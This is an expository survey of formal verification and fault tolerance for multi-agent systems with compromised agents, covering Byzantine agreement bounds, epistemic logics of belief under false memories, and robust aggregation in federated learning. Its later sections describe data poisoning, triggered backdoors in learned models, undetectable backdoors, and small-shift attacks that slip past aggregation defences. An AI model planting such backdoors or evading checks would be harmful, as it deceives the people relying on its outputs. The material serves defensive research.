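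Counter abstraction records only how many agents are in each local state, not which ones. A hundred trains with three local states each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of states, but only 5,151 combinations of counts. To cover every *n*, the formal model also has to simplify the counts, for example by distinguishing only zero, one and more than one.

Counting works best when agents are interchangeable, but the personal AI modules in a ring are not. Each receives learned models from one particular neighbour, and a count of the modules at each level of quality does not show which modules are neighbours. John and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable even for rings in which small identical agents pass around a single token. The published results for the AI modules cover only small, fixed numbers of modules.

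People can also write a general proof themselves and check it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of the reasoning. They usually look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every event, however many agents there are. Bondarev and colleagues report that this approach gives the strongest guarantees but takes a lot of work, and that a small change to the protocol may require extensive revision of the proof. One such proof, for Algorand, shows that nodes can never certify two different blocks in the same round, even if an attacker controls the delivery of every message. The four-node study built this property into its formal model rather than proving it.

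### One faulty agent in every λ

Larger systems should usually tolerate more compromised agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore fix the ratio of faulty agents instead of their number. For a whole number λ, they ask whether a property holds in every system of *n* agents of which ⌊*n*/λ⌋ may be faulty (*n*/λ rounded down). If λ is 4, a group of three has no faulty agents, a group of four has one and a group of ten has two.

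An ordinary parameterised check can't answer this question directly because it covers every mixture of honest and faulty agents, so a failure might come from a group in which nearly all are faulty.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio get around this with a start-up phase. Every agent begins without a role. The environment, a component that represents the agents' surroundings, then assigns roles one at a time. It makes λ − 1 agents honest and the next one faulty, then repeats the pattern. (Their text gives the number of honest agents for each faulty one as λ − 1 in some places and λ in others, but only λ − 1 fits their formal definition.) The phase ends with an event that involves all the agents at once. From then on, each agent follows either the honest template or the one with injected faults.

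Every system built this way has the right share of faulty agents. If *S*ᶠ is the original system with faults and *S*^λ is the version with the start-up phase, their theorem is:

*S*ᶠ satisfies φ at ratio 1/λ if and only if *S*^λ satisfies φ for every number of agents.

The right-hand side is an ordinary parameterised problem, which an existing tool can check. The method allows an agent to act alone, with the environment or together with all the others, but two agents can't share an event that excludes the rest. It also handles only properties about what happens on every path.

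Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the method to Alpha, an algorithm that keeps a swarm of mobile robots together. The robots move on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges are joined, and each detects others within a range of 1. A robot is connected if it has at least two neighbours. A robot that loses its connection turns around, and once reconnected it makes a random 90-degree turn and keeps moving. The property φ is that every non-faulty robot knows it will be connected infinitely often, so it never loses the swarm permanently. Faulty robots might move in the wrong direction, misjudge whether they are connected or stay in the wrong mode of movement.

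The four requirements checked ranged from "φ always holds" to "φ eventually holds again after a fault". All four held at λ = 4 and failed at λ = 3. The first requirement implies the other three, and because it held at λ = 4, the faults there never disturbed φ.

These checks test swarms with 25% and 33% faulty robots, but no shares in between. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the algorithm tolerates any share below 33%, but a whole-number λ can't represent a share of 30%.

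The failure at λ = 3 may also be limited to small swarms, since one failing size is enough for a negative result and the paper doesn't report which size failed. In a swarm of three with one faulty robot, each of the other two needs both of its companions nearby, so everyone is disconnected if one robot wanders off. A swarm of 300 with 100 faulty robots might hold together much better. But 300 robots on a grid of 25 cells could hardly avoid each other, so the positive result is weak evidence about large swarms in open terrain.

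### Why agreement requires *n* > 3*f*

The exact limit for Byzantine agreement has been known since the early 1980s. If every message arrives within a known time, *n* agents can agree despite *f* Byzantine ones among them if and only if *n* > 3*f*, so more than two thirds of the agents must be honest.

A group of three agents shows why one liar in three is too many. A leader sends an order, "accept" or "reject", to two followers, who then tell each other what they heard. All honest agents must do the same thing, and if the leader is honest, they must follow its order.

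Suppose the first follower hears "accept" from the leader, but the second follower reports hearing "reject". Either the second follower is lying or the leader gave two different orders, and the first follower can't tell which. If the second follower is lying, the leader is honest and the first follower must accept. Both situations look the same to the first follower, so it must accept in either case. By the same reasoning, if the second follower hears "reject" from the leader and the first follower reports hearing "accept", the second follower must reject. A lying leader can therefore send "accept" to the first follower and "reject" to the second, and the two honest followers will do opposite things.

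Further rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep telling the same story. Adding agents doesn't help either if the proportion of liars stays the same. If six agents could tolerate two liars, then three agents could each simulate two of the six and tolerate one liar, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that a follower can misquote the leader. If the leader signs each order with an unforgeable digital signature, a follower can't invent an order, and the bound no longer applies. The bound applies again, even with signatures, when nobody knows how long messages may take. An agent can then wait for only *n* − *f* messages, since *f* agents may never send any. Two honest agents may hear from different sets of *n* − *f* senders, and these sets may share as few as *n* − 2*f* members. At least one shared member must be honest, or the liars could send the two agents conflicting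 messages. This requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, which again gives *n* > 3*f*.

If message delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement with even one faulty agent. Practical protocols either use randomness or assume that message delays eventually become bounded. If a group of language-model agents seems to tolerate more faulty agents than the *n* > 3*f* bound allows, its task, network or lying agents must differ from those assumed here.

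### Proving a broadcast algorithm for every *n*

Honest agents can protect themselves by counting messages. Suppose that *f* of the *n* agents are Byzantine and the designers allow for up to *t*, with *f* ≤ *t* and *n* > 3*t*. An agent that receives the same message from *t* + 1 different senders knows that at least one of them is honest. A rule that waits for a minimum number of messages, such as *t* + 1, is called a threshold guard.

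John and colleagues verified a broadcast algorithm by Srikanth and Toueg that has two of these guards. At the start, some honest agents may have received a broadcast and others not. The rules are:

- An agent sends an echo to everyone, once, if it received the broadcast or has echoes from *t* + 1 senders.
- An agent accepts the broadcast when it has echoes from *n* − *t* senders.

They checked three properties. If no honest agent received the broadcast, no honest agent ever accepts it. If every honest agent received it, at least one eventually accepts it. If one honest agent accepts it, every honest agent eventually does.

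The number of echoes has no upper limit when *n* can be anything, but the rules only compare it with *t* + 1 and *n* − *t*. John and colleagues therefore replace the exact number with one of four intervals: 0, 1 to *t*, *t* + 1 to *n* − *t* − 1, and *n* − *t* or more. They use the same intervals to count how many agents are in each local state. They model the Byzantine agents only through their effect on honest agents, each of which may receive up to *f* echoes that no honest agent sent. This single formal model represents every permitted combination of *n*, *t* and *f*, and it is finite, so an ordinary model checker can search it.

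This abstraction allows some runs that no real system has. If an agent has between 1 and *t* echoes and receives another, the formal model allows its count either to stay in the same interval or to move to the next. The tool can therefore find false counterexamples, which it has to eliminate by refining the formal model, sometimes with hints from the user. This process is not guaranteed to end, but it did for the broadcast algorithm, and the three proofs took 3, 18 and 21 seconds.

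John and colleagues then weakened the assumption *n* > 3*t* to *n* ≥ 3*t*. The first two properties still held, but the third failed. For example, with three agents and *t* = 1, an agent accepts after two echoes. One could be its own and the other from the liar, which sends nothing to the remaining agent. That agent has only one echo, so it neither sends its own nor accepts.

With four agents, an agent accepts once it has three echoes, and at least two of those come from honest agents. Those two echoes reach everyone, which is enough for every honest agent to send an echo. All three honest agents then have three echoes and accept.

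When the researchers instead let *f* exceed *t* by one, all three properties failed. They also verified a variant that needs only *n* > 2*t* because it assumes faulty agents must send the same message to everyone. The malicious voters in the four-node Algorand study are under the same restriction, which makes them easier to resist than truly Byzantine ones.

### A consensus protocol in use

A broadcast algorithm may leave the other agents waiting if the sender is faulty, but a consensus protocol must reach a decision. This makes liveness harder to prove for consensus, and only about 30% of the works that Bondarev and colleagues surveyed address it.

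In *Holistic Verification of Blockchain Consensus* (2022), Bertrand, Gramoli and colleagues verified the consensus algorithm of the Red Belly Blockchain for every *n* and every *f* < *n*/3, including agreement and termination (every honest agent eventually decides). This is one of the most complete results for a deployed protocol. They used threshold automata, which describe an agent as a set of local states with threshold guards on the moves between them. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) presents several such methods as a way around the undecidability of the general problem.

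The agents have to agree on 0 or 1, and they proceed in rounds. In each round, an agent broadcasts its current value, and threshold guards like those above determine which values the other agents consider. The agent then collects reports from *n* − *t* agents. If the reports contain only one value, the agent keeps that value, and it also decides on it if it matches the round's value, which is 0 in even rounds and 1 in odd ones. If the reports contain both values, the agent switches to the round's value.

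The algorithm was too large to verify as a single formal model. A computation on 64 processor cores could not prove even agreement within three days. Bertrand and colleagues then verified the broadcast on its own. In the formal model of the whole algorithm, they replaced the broadcast with a smaller part that relies on the properties they had proved. The two stages together took about 70 seconds on a laptop.

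Termination depends on a fairness assumption that, in some round, the first value the broadcast delivers to every honest agent is the one that matches the round. Without it, the honest agents may never decide, as an example from Bertrand and colleagues shows. Another version of the algorithm uses a coordinator and timeouts and is designed to terminate once message delays are bounded, but they checked the version without them. Their tool can handle only properties of two consecutive rounds, so they combined these results by hand into proofs about the whole run.

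*Stabl* (2024), a study of fault tolerance in blockchains, describes the algorithm as verified to solve consensus in every possible execution and for any system size. That claim is correct for agreement but too strong for termination.

*Shipwright* (2025) presents a framework for machine-checked proofs about implementations, whereas Bertrand and colleagues started from pseudocode. It uses the framework to prove safety and liveness for an implementation of PBFT, an older Byzantine consensus protocol. The proof assumes that Byzantine nodes can't forge signatures or flood the network with endless messages.

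A proof that holds for every *n* still requires *f* < *n*/3 in the group that votes. According to *Stabl*, Red Belly periodically samples its consensus participants from a larger population, and Algorand draws a new committee at every step. If 30% of a large population is compromised, the population is within the bound, but a random committee of ten, which can tolerate only three compromised members, will have four or more about 35% of the time.

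## What honest agents can know about compromised ones

The bound *n* > 3*f* lets honest agents agree without finding out which of the others are compromised, but only while the number of compromised agents stays within the bound. A system that runs for years may have to exclude or repair agents as they fail, which requires identifying them.

Suppose a rule allows an agent to exclude a module only if the module is compromised. An agent that excludes modules without knowing whether they are compromised will sometimes break the rule. More generally, if an action requires a condition to be true, the agent must know that it is true before acting. *Communication Modalities* calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle.

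### Knowledge and the brain in a vat

An agent can rely only on its local state, which records the events it has observed, the messages it has received and the actions it has taken. Let *rᵢ*(*t*) be agent *i*'s local state at time *t* in run *r*. The agent knows φ at that point, written *Kᵢ*φ, if φ is true at every time *t′* in every run *r′* where *r′ᵢ*(*t′*) = *rᵢ*(*t*). For example, a train in the tunnel knows that the signal is red, because the signal is red in every reachable state where that train is in the tunnel. A train that is away doesn't know whether the other train is in the tunnel.

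This definition causes trouble when agents can be fully Byzantine, with false perceptions and memories. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) explain that in an asynchronous system of this kind, no agent can ever know that a particular event took place, or that it is itself honest. (In this work, an agent counts as honest until its first fault.) The proof borrows a thought experiment from philosophy, in which a brain in a vat receives signals that imitate a normal life:

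1. Take any run *r* in which agent *i* has a record of some event *e*. Every agent in *r* may be honest.
2. Construct a second run *r′* in which agent *i* is compromised from the start. Whenever agent *i* records something in *r*, the environment writes the same entry into its record in *r′*, but nothing behind the entry really happens.
3. Let the other agents stay idle in *r′*, so that *e* doesn't happen to them either.
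4. Agent *i* now has the same local state in both runs. Since *e* took place in *r* but not in *r′*, agent *i* doesn't know in *r* that *e* took place.
5. Agent *i* is honest in *r* and compromised in *r′*, so it doesn't know in *r* that it is honest.

Agent *i* cannot distinguish the two runs by reasoning, because any calculation on its record gives the same result in both. It therefore lacks this knowledge whenever such a fault is possible, even if none occurs.

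However, Kuznets and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes know that it is compromised by comparing its recorded actions with its protocol. If the record contains an action that the protocol forbids, the agent is compromised in every run that fits the record.

### Which assumptions a designer can drop

The argument works only if the environment can replace an agent's genuine events with false ones, make an agent faulty at any time, and make the other agents skip rounds. Every finite beginning of a run must also have a permitted continuation. A guarantee that messages will eventually arrive doesn't block the argument, because the environment can still deliver them later.

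The most direct solution is to restrict the faults. If agents can only crash or fail to send messages, their records contain nothing false, and step 2 is impossible. An agent that receives a message then knows that someone sent it. But a proof that assumes only these faults doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the record.

Trusted hardware can have a similar effect. If it guarantees that nobody can tamper with an agent's log of incoming messages, the agent can know that those messages arrived, though not that their senders were honest. A designer could also assume that one monitoring component never fails, which would let that component rely on all its own observations. In both cases, the hardware's reliability becomes part of the threat model.

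*The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) proves that brain-in-a-vat runs, in which an agent's record of events is fabricated, remain possible even if all agents act in lockstep with perfectly synchronised clocks. An agent can use its clock to date an entry in its record, but not to tell whether the entry is genuine.

### One warning, three notions

Since knowledge is out of reach, honest agents need something weaker to act on. An agent *believes* φ if it knows that φ is true provided that it is itself honest:

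*Bᵢ*φ = *Kᵢ*(honestᵢ → φ)

The definition of belief excludes every run in which the agent is compromised, including the brain-in-a-vat runs, so whatever an honest agent believes is true. A compromised agent may have false beliefs, but it need not follow the protocol anyway, so designers lose nothing by writing rules in terms of belief. Every agent believes that it is honest because "if I am honest, I am honest" is always true, so this belief is not evidence of honesty.

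Belief still doesn't describe what an agent learns from a message, because the sender may be lying. For this, researchers use a notion called *hope*:

*Hⱼ*φ = honestⱼ → *Bⱼ*φ

This means that if agent *j* is honest, it believes φ. According to *Communication Modalities*, a message φ from *j* carries exactly this information.

Suppose, for example, that five AI modules can send each other warnings directly, and that at most one of them is compromised. Honest modules send only warnings they believe. Module 2 warns module 1 that module 3 is compromised, and module 4 later sends module 1 the same warning. Let φ be "module 3 is compromised".

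| What module 1 might have | Formula | After one warning | After two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that module 3 is compromised | *K₁*φ | No | No |
| Belief that module 3 is compromised | *B₁*φ | No | Yes |
| Belief that module 2, if honest, believes it | *B₁H₂*φ | Yes | Yes |

If module 1 is honest, it can conclude from one warning only that module 2 or module 3 is compromised. It could exclude both, but one of them would be honest. A compromised module could exploit a rule of excluding both to remove an honest one, although it would be excluded too.

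The second warning is enough for module 1 to believe the warning, by the same counting as in a threshold guard. Modules 2 and 4 can't both be compromised, so at least one of the warnings is true. But even *f* + 1 matching messages can't give module 1 knowledge, because its record of receiving them may be false.

The warnings also have to arrive by independent routes. Kuznets and colleagues prove that an agent can gain hope that an event occurred only through a chain of messages whose senders are all still honest when they send them. If unsigned warnings could travel only around the ring, module 1 would receive all of them from the same neighbour, which could have invented every one, so more warnings would add no evidence.

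### From suspicion to exclusion

Module 2 needs a reason for its warning. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Schlögl and Schmid, 2023) gives an algorithm that an agent can use to work out from its own record which other agents it believes to be faulty. The algorithm uses two kinds of evidence: messages that no honest agent could have sent, and reports from enough other agents.

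As an honest agent identifies compromised ones, it needs fewer matching messages to make later decisions. If at most two agents are compromised, it normally needs three matching messages. Once it has identified one compromised agent, two matching messages from the others are enough, and once it has identified both, one message from any other agent is enough.

In the ring of AI modules, a reported quality of 5 would expose the sender as compromised, because the maximum is 2. But the impersonator never reports more than 2, and an honest module could truthfully report the same number, so no algorithm that looks only at these messages can identify the impersonator. To detect it, the receiver would have to test the learned model itself.

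Even if one agent has good evidence, the group may split unless all the honest agents exclude the same culprit. Fruzsa and colleagues study a problem with this structure, called Firing Rebels with Relay, in which agents may observe an event START and must then all perform an action FIRE. For exclusion, START could be the discovery of an impossible message and FIRE the exclusion of its sender. The problem simplifies Srikanth and Toueg's broadcast and keeps two of its requirements. An honest agent fires only if START occurred at an honest agent, and if one honest agent fires, every honest agent eventually does. Every honest agent must also eventually fire if at least 2*f* + 1 agents learn that START occurred at an honest agent.

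If agents can only crash, each can fire and notify everyone as soon as it observes START or receives a notification. If agents can be Byzantine, one false notification would make the whole group fire under this rule. Since at most *f* agents are compromised, a threshold of 2*f* + 1 includes at least *f* + 1 honest agents, which is enough to convince the rest.

### Checking whether agents can diagnose a fault

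When the possible faults are restricted, a model checker can establish in advance which agents will be able to identify them. In 2010, Ezekiel and Lomuscio, in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, automated this for systems with injected faults. Agent *i* can diagnose fault *j* if the following formula is true:

¬E(¬injectedⱼ U (injectedⱼ ∧ ¬AF *Kᵢ*(injectingⱼ ∨ stoppedⱼ)))

Here *injecting* means that the fault can occur at the current step, and *stopped* means that it has occurred but no longer can. The formula rules out any run in which the fault occurs and agent *i* might never know that it can occur or has occurred.

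Sometimes an agent can tell only that one of several faults has happened. The tool therefore looks for the smallest groups of faults to which the agent can narrow down the possibilities. It tries single faults first, then pairs, and so on, and skips any group that contains a smaller group it has already found. With *m* possible faults, 2^(*m*−1) groups include a given fault, which is 8 groups for four faults and 524,288 for twenty.

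Ezekiel and Lomuscio applied the tool to a token ring, a local network in which computers pass a token around a circle. Their formal model had six nodes and about 230,000 reachable states, and the analysis took 22 minutes. One node was the active monitor, which handles soft faults (those that don't require disconnecting a node), and the others were standby monitors. The researchers injected one soft fault, in which node 2 stopped sending, and three hard faults, in which nodes 3 and 6 stopped sending and node 4 stopped receiving.

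Only the active monitor could diagnose the soft fault, and it couldn't tell that fault from a hard one. Every monitor could tell that a hard fault had occurred somewhere on the ring, and could diagnose one that affected itself or its nearest upstream neighbour. This was enough for each node to do its part in the repair.

The nodes can have knowledge here because the formal model contains only these four faults, none of which gives a node false memories. If a node could also send a false fault report, some states that now reveal a fault might look the same as states without one. Adding faults to a formal model can only remove such knowledge.

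### Repairing an agent

Most proofs about Byzantine agents assume that a compromised agent stays compromised. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) presents a logic in which an agent can become honest again. For each agent, the designer writes a formula that is true in exactly the states where the agent should be honest after the update. A typical formula for agent *a* is "*a* is honest, or condition φ holds". The first part keeps an honest agent honest, and φ determines when a compromised one is repaired.

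The choice of φ depends on what the agents can know or believe:

| Condition for repairing agent *a* | Effect when agents may be Byzantine |
|---|---|
| Another agent knows that *a* is compromised | Generally useless, because other agents can't have this knowledge |
| *a* knows that it is compromised | Possible, but misses faults that leave no trace in *a*'s record |
| One other agent believes that *a* is compromised | Possible, but that agent may itself be compromised and wrong |
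| At least *f* + 1 agents believe that *a* is compromised | Applies only if *a* really is compromised, provided that at most *f* agents are |

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that, under the last condition, a repair reduces the maximum number of compromised agents from *f* to *f* − 1. The system can then withstand another failure, so it may survive more than *f* failures over its lifetime.

A repair rule can have unintended effects even if the software implements it perfectly. One of their examples is a fail-safe rule under which an agent becomes honest if it knows that it is compromised, and otherwise shuts itself down. An honest agent can never know that it is compromised, because it isn't, so the rule shuts down every honest agent. This might be acceptable as a brief emergency stop before a restart, but not if the designer expected the honest agents to keep working. Designers can use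 the logic to check for such effects before anyone builds the system.

An agent that becomes honest again can't resume work immediately, because its record may still contain false entries, such as a protocol step it never performed. The logic includes a separate operation for correcting local states. Engineers may replace the agent's state with one that a majority of agents support, or restore an earlier copy and replay the messages since then. Both methods use information from other agents, so enough of those agents must be reliable.

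The updates can be public, so that every agent is certain what has changed, or private, so that agents may be unsure about repairs elsewhere. Public updates suit a central repair unit, and private ones suit some distributed schemes. In both cases, the logic describes only the moment a repair succeeds, not how long the repair takes or whether an attacker can use the same weakness to compromise the agent again.

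### Consensus protocols that wait too long

A protocol can also fail to use knowledge that its agents already have. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) looked for such cases with MCK, a model checker for the logic of knowledge. Although the problem they studied is called Byzantine Agreement, they considered agents that can crash or omit messages but can't lie.

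In the FloodSet protocol, each agent keeps a set of the values it has seen and broadcasts the set every round. If up to *t* agents may crash, the agents wait for *t* + 1 rounds and then choose the lowest value in their sets. Checking the protocol with MCK showed that three agents could safely decide after two rounds instead of three when *t* = 2.

Two surviving agents can have different sets only if an agent has crashed in every round so far, because after any round without a crash, all the survivors have received the same values. With three agents, a crash in each of two rounds leaves only one survivor, so two rounds are enough to rule out disagreement. Alpturer and colleagues later proved for every *n* that *n* − 1 rounds are enough when *t* is at least *n* − 1.

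They also checked a version in which agents count the messages they receive in each round. An agent that hears only from itself knows that all the others have crashed, so it can decide immediately. Hearing from one other agent is not enough for an early decision.

These improvements save time but don't make the protocol safer. The same kind of check could reveal the opposite and more serious mistake, in which agents decide before they have the necessary knowledge. But knowledge checks are slow. Within ten minutes, MCK could check FloodSet with five agents, but with six it finished only when at most one could crash. For another protocol, it couldn't finish the knowledge check with three agents, although it checked ordinary temporal requirements with five in about two minutes.

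### Correcting a single error

Agents can sometimes correct errors without finding out who or what caused them. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each start with one secret, either 0 or 1. The agents call each other in pairs and exchange all the secrets they have. At most one value in one call may arrive wrong, and all the agents know this limit.

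Suppose at most one error can occur, and Alice calls Bob three times, receiving 1, then 0, then 1 as the value of his secret. After the second call, she knows only that one of the two values is wrong. After the third, she knows that the secret is 1, because 0 would require two errors. She also knows that every other value she has received is correct, because the one possible error occurred in the second call.

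If every pair of agents keeps calling each other, every agent eventually knows all the correct secrets, even without a central coordinator. Before that, however, they may agree on a wrong value. In one four-agent example, Alice receives Bob's secret incorrectly and passes it on to Carol and Dave. She then calls Bob twice more and corrects her own copy, but Carol and Dave still have the wrong value and have heard nothing that conflicts with it. If the agents stopped as soon as each had a full set of secrets without conflicts, the error would remain.

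Guarding against an error takes extra calls even if no error occurs. When errors are impossible, eight calls are enough for each of four agents to know that all four have every secret. If one error is possible, those eight calls are not enough, but twelve are, with each pair calling twice.

Cignarale and colleagues leave Byzantine agents to future work. Repeated calls wouldn't be enough against them, because a Byzantine agent could give the same false value every time.

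## Corrupted learned models and robust aggregation

Repeated calls can settle whether a secret is 0 or 1, because only one value is correct. A learned model is harder to check because it may consist of millions of numbers, called parameters, and honest modules with different data will arrive at different ones. The formal models of the AI modules reduce a learned model to a quality between 0 and 2, so they can't represent one that scores well on ordinary tests but does harm in special cases.

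### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts what a model learns, either through the training data or through the updates that participants send during training. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, which a quality score would reveal. Poisoning can also be selective. For example, it might teach a loan-assessment system to reject every applicant from one district without changing its other decisions. If 1% of the test cases come from that district, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

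A backdoor is more selective still. The learned model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular feature, the trigger, which makes it give an answer of the attacker's choice. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, define this for image classifiers with two conditions. Let *f* be the learned model, *x* an image with correct label *y*, *x* ⊕ τ the same image with the trigger added, and *t* the attacker's chosen label:

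- *f*(*x*) = *y* with probability close to 1
- *f*(*x* ⊕ τ) = *t* with probability close to 1

An ordinary test checks only the first condition, so a learned model with a backdoor can pass it. In one experiment, 16 nodes trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and exchanged learned models with their neighbours. One node was an attacker, and its backdoor eventually worked more than 60% of the time on average in the honest nodes' learned models and more than 80% in those of its direct neighbours.

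Inspecting a model more closely may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any learned model, so that nobody can find it by trying inputs. For certain learning algorithms, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector who has the training data and every parameter. In that case the attacker can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A protocol that checks each module's data and training steps would therefore have to check its source of randomness too.

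### One attacker and an average

Researchers can prove a theorem about the rule that merges the participants' updates, instead of searching a formal model's states. Such a theorem can cover updates of any length and any value, unlike a list of states. Much of this work concerns federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send updates to a central server. In each round, the server sends out the current parameters. Each participant uses its own data to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and returns the result, called a gradient. The server merges the gradients and uses the result to adjust the parameters.

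Suppose an update is a single number, nine honest participants each send 1, and a tenth participant is an attacker. If the server takes the mean, the attacker can send −59, which makes the result (9 − 59)/10 = −5. The attacker could get any other result the same way. The median stays at 1 whatever the attacker sends.

Weighting the participants differently doesn't solve the problem. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no linear rule tolerates even one Byzantine participant. A linear rule multiplies each update *Vᵢ* by a fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adds the results. If participant *n* wants the total to be *U*, it sends

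*Vₙ* = (*U* − λ₁*V₁* − … − λₙ₋₁*Vₙ₋₁*) / λₙ

With ten weights of 0.1 and *U* = −5, this gives −59. The server could stop the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would have to know which participant was the attacker. To use the exact formula, the attacker must know the other updates, as Byzantine participants do in this threat model. An attacker who doesn't know them can still ruin the result by sending a huge number.

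### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Three rules appear throughout the literature. For updates with many parameters, the first two treat each parameter separately.

The median takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle values. The trimmed mean discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest values and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of attackers the designers allow for. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) shows why trimming works. If an attacker's value is higher than every honest value, only other attackers' values can be as high, so it is among the top *f* and is discarded. The same applies to values lower than every honest one. Any attacker's value that remains therefore lies between two honest values.

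The number *f* must be at least the number of attackers. If two of ten participants send −59 and the rule trims only one value from each end, one −59 remains and the result is (7 − 59)/8 = −6.5. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that the trimmed mean has no guarantee when there are more than *f* attackers.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which selects one whole update by its distance from the others. A simpler rule would select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the rest, but two attackers can defeat it. Suppose eight honest participants send 1, one attacker sends 1,000 and the other sends 112. The mean of all ten values is 112, and the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to a set of values, so the rule selects 112. The first attacker sends 1,000 only to raise the mean to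 the second attacker's value.

Krum prevents this by comparing each update only with its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, which is six in this example. An honest update has six neighbours at distance 0, so its score is 0. The update of 112 scores 6 × 111² = 73,926. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which is 1. The proof requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, so ten participants can include up to three attackers. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. It was already popular in practice when *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) supplied a proof of its robustness.

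All three rules require that attackers supply only a minority of the updates being merged. Each AI module in the ring merges just two learned models at a time, its own and its neighbour's. If the neighbour is compromised, half the inputs are bad, and taking the median doesn't help because the median of two numbers is their mean. The module would have to collect learned models from several other modules before merging for any of these rules to help.

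### What "robust" means

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition that covers all three rules. Let *x₁*, …, *xₙ* be the updates, of which up to *f* may come from attackers. A rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust if, for every group *S* of *n* − *f* updates with average *x̄*,

‖*F*(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) − *x̄*‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖*xᵢ* − *x̄*‖² over *S*)

The condition covers every group of that size because nobody knows which updates are honest. For the honest group, it requires the squared distance between the output and the honest average to be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. If all the honest updates are 1, their variance is 0, so the output must be 1.

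The smallest achievable κ depends on the ratio *r* = *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). The table omits constant factors, so it shows how the coefficients grow but not which rule is best.

| Rule | κ, without constants | 1 attacker in 10 | 3 attackers in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | (1 + *r*)² | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Trimmed mean | *r*(1 + *r*) | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Krum | 1 + *r* | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Lower limit for any rule | *r* | 0.13 | 0.75 |

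The constants can matter. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the full coefficient for the trimmed mean as 6*r*(1 + *r*), which is 0.84 with one attacker in ten. This coefficient falls towards zero as the share of attackers does, while those of the median and Krum stay near a constant because both methods ignore most of the honest updates even when nobody is attacking.

To correct this, Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself, before applying the rule. This mixing reduces the variance of the honest updates. Any of the standard rules then comes within a constant factor of the lower limit, provided that the share of attackers is small enough.

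A robust rule also gives a guarantee about training as a whole. Let *G*² be a limit on how much the honest participants' gradients vary because their data differ. After *T* rounds with an (*f*, κ)-robust rule, training produces parameters at which the squared gradient of the honest participants' average error is at most

4κ*G*² + *C*/*T*

where *C* depends on the starting point and on how smoothly the error changes. A gradient of zero means that no small adjustment would noticeably reduce the error. The second term shrinks with more training, but the first doesn't. If the honest participants all have the same kind of data, *G* is 0 and the attackers can only slow the training down. Otherwise some error may remain forever, and Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid an error proportional to (*f*/*n*)*G*² in the worst case.

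### Honest participants who differ

An example shows why this error is unavoidable. Suppose a server receives seven updates equal to 0 and three equal to 3, and up to three of the ten participants may be attackers. If the attackers sent the 3s, the honest average is 0. If they sent three of the 0s, the honest updates are four 0s and three 3s, which average 9/7 (about 1.29). The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one.

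The definition requires an answer of 0 in the first case because the honest updates have no variance. In the second case, an answer of 0 has a squared error of 81/49, and the variance of the honest updates is 108/49. The ratio of error to variance is 0.75, which equals the lower limit in the table for three attackers in ten.

In practice, the three participants who sent 3 might speak a minority dialect. Taking the median would discard their values, so the learned model would fit them badly even if no attacker joined.

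Attackers can also exploit the differences between honest participants. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that small, coordinated changes within the honest spread could get past the defences of the time and either disrupt training or plant a backdoor. Suppose the nine honest updates are 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, so that their mean and median are both 1. An attacker who sends 0.6 looks exactly like an honest participant, but lowers the median to 0.95. This shift is well within what the definition allows. After a hundred such rounds, however, the parameter has moved by 95 instead of 100, because a consistent shift adds up over time, while random differences between honest updates tend to cancel out.

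Rules that discard outliers can do worse than no defence. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested several rules against this kind of small-shift attack with participants whose data differed, and introduced a new rule, FedTether. The table shows the share of images that the resulting models classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 40% attackers | CIFAR-100, 30% attackers |
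|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 14.8% | 20.2% |
| Median | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| FedTether | 56.6% | 35.3% |
| Plain averaging | Almost the same as FedTether | 35.5% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so Multi-Krum had learned very little. Plain averaging probably did well because an attacker who stays within the spread of honest updates can move the mean only slightly, whereas the robust rules also discarded useful honest updates. Averaging is still unsafe, because an attacker who knew the server was using it would send something like −59 instead.

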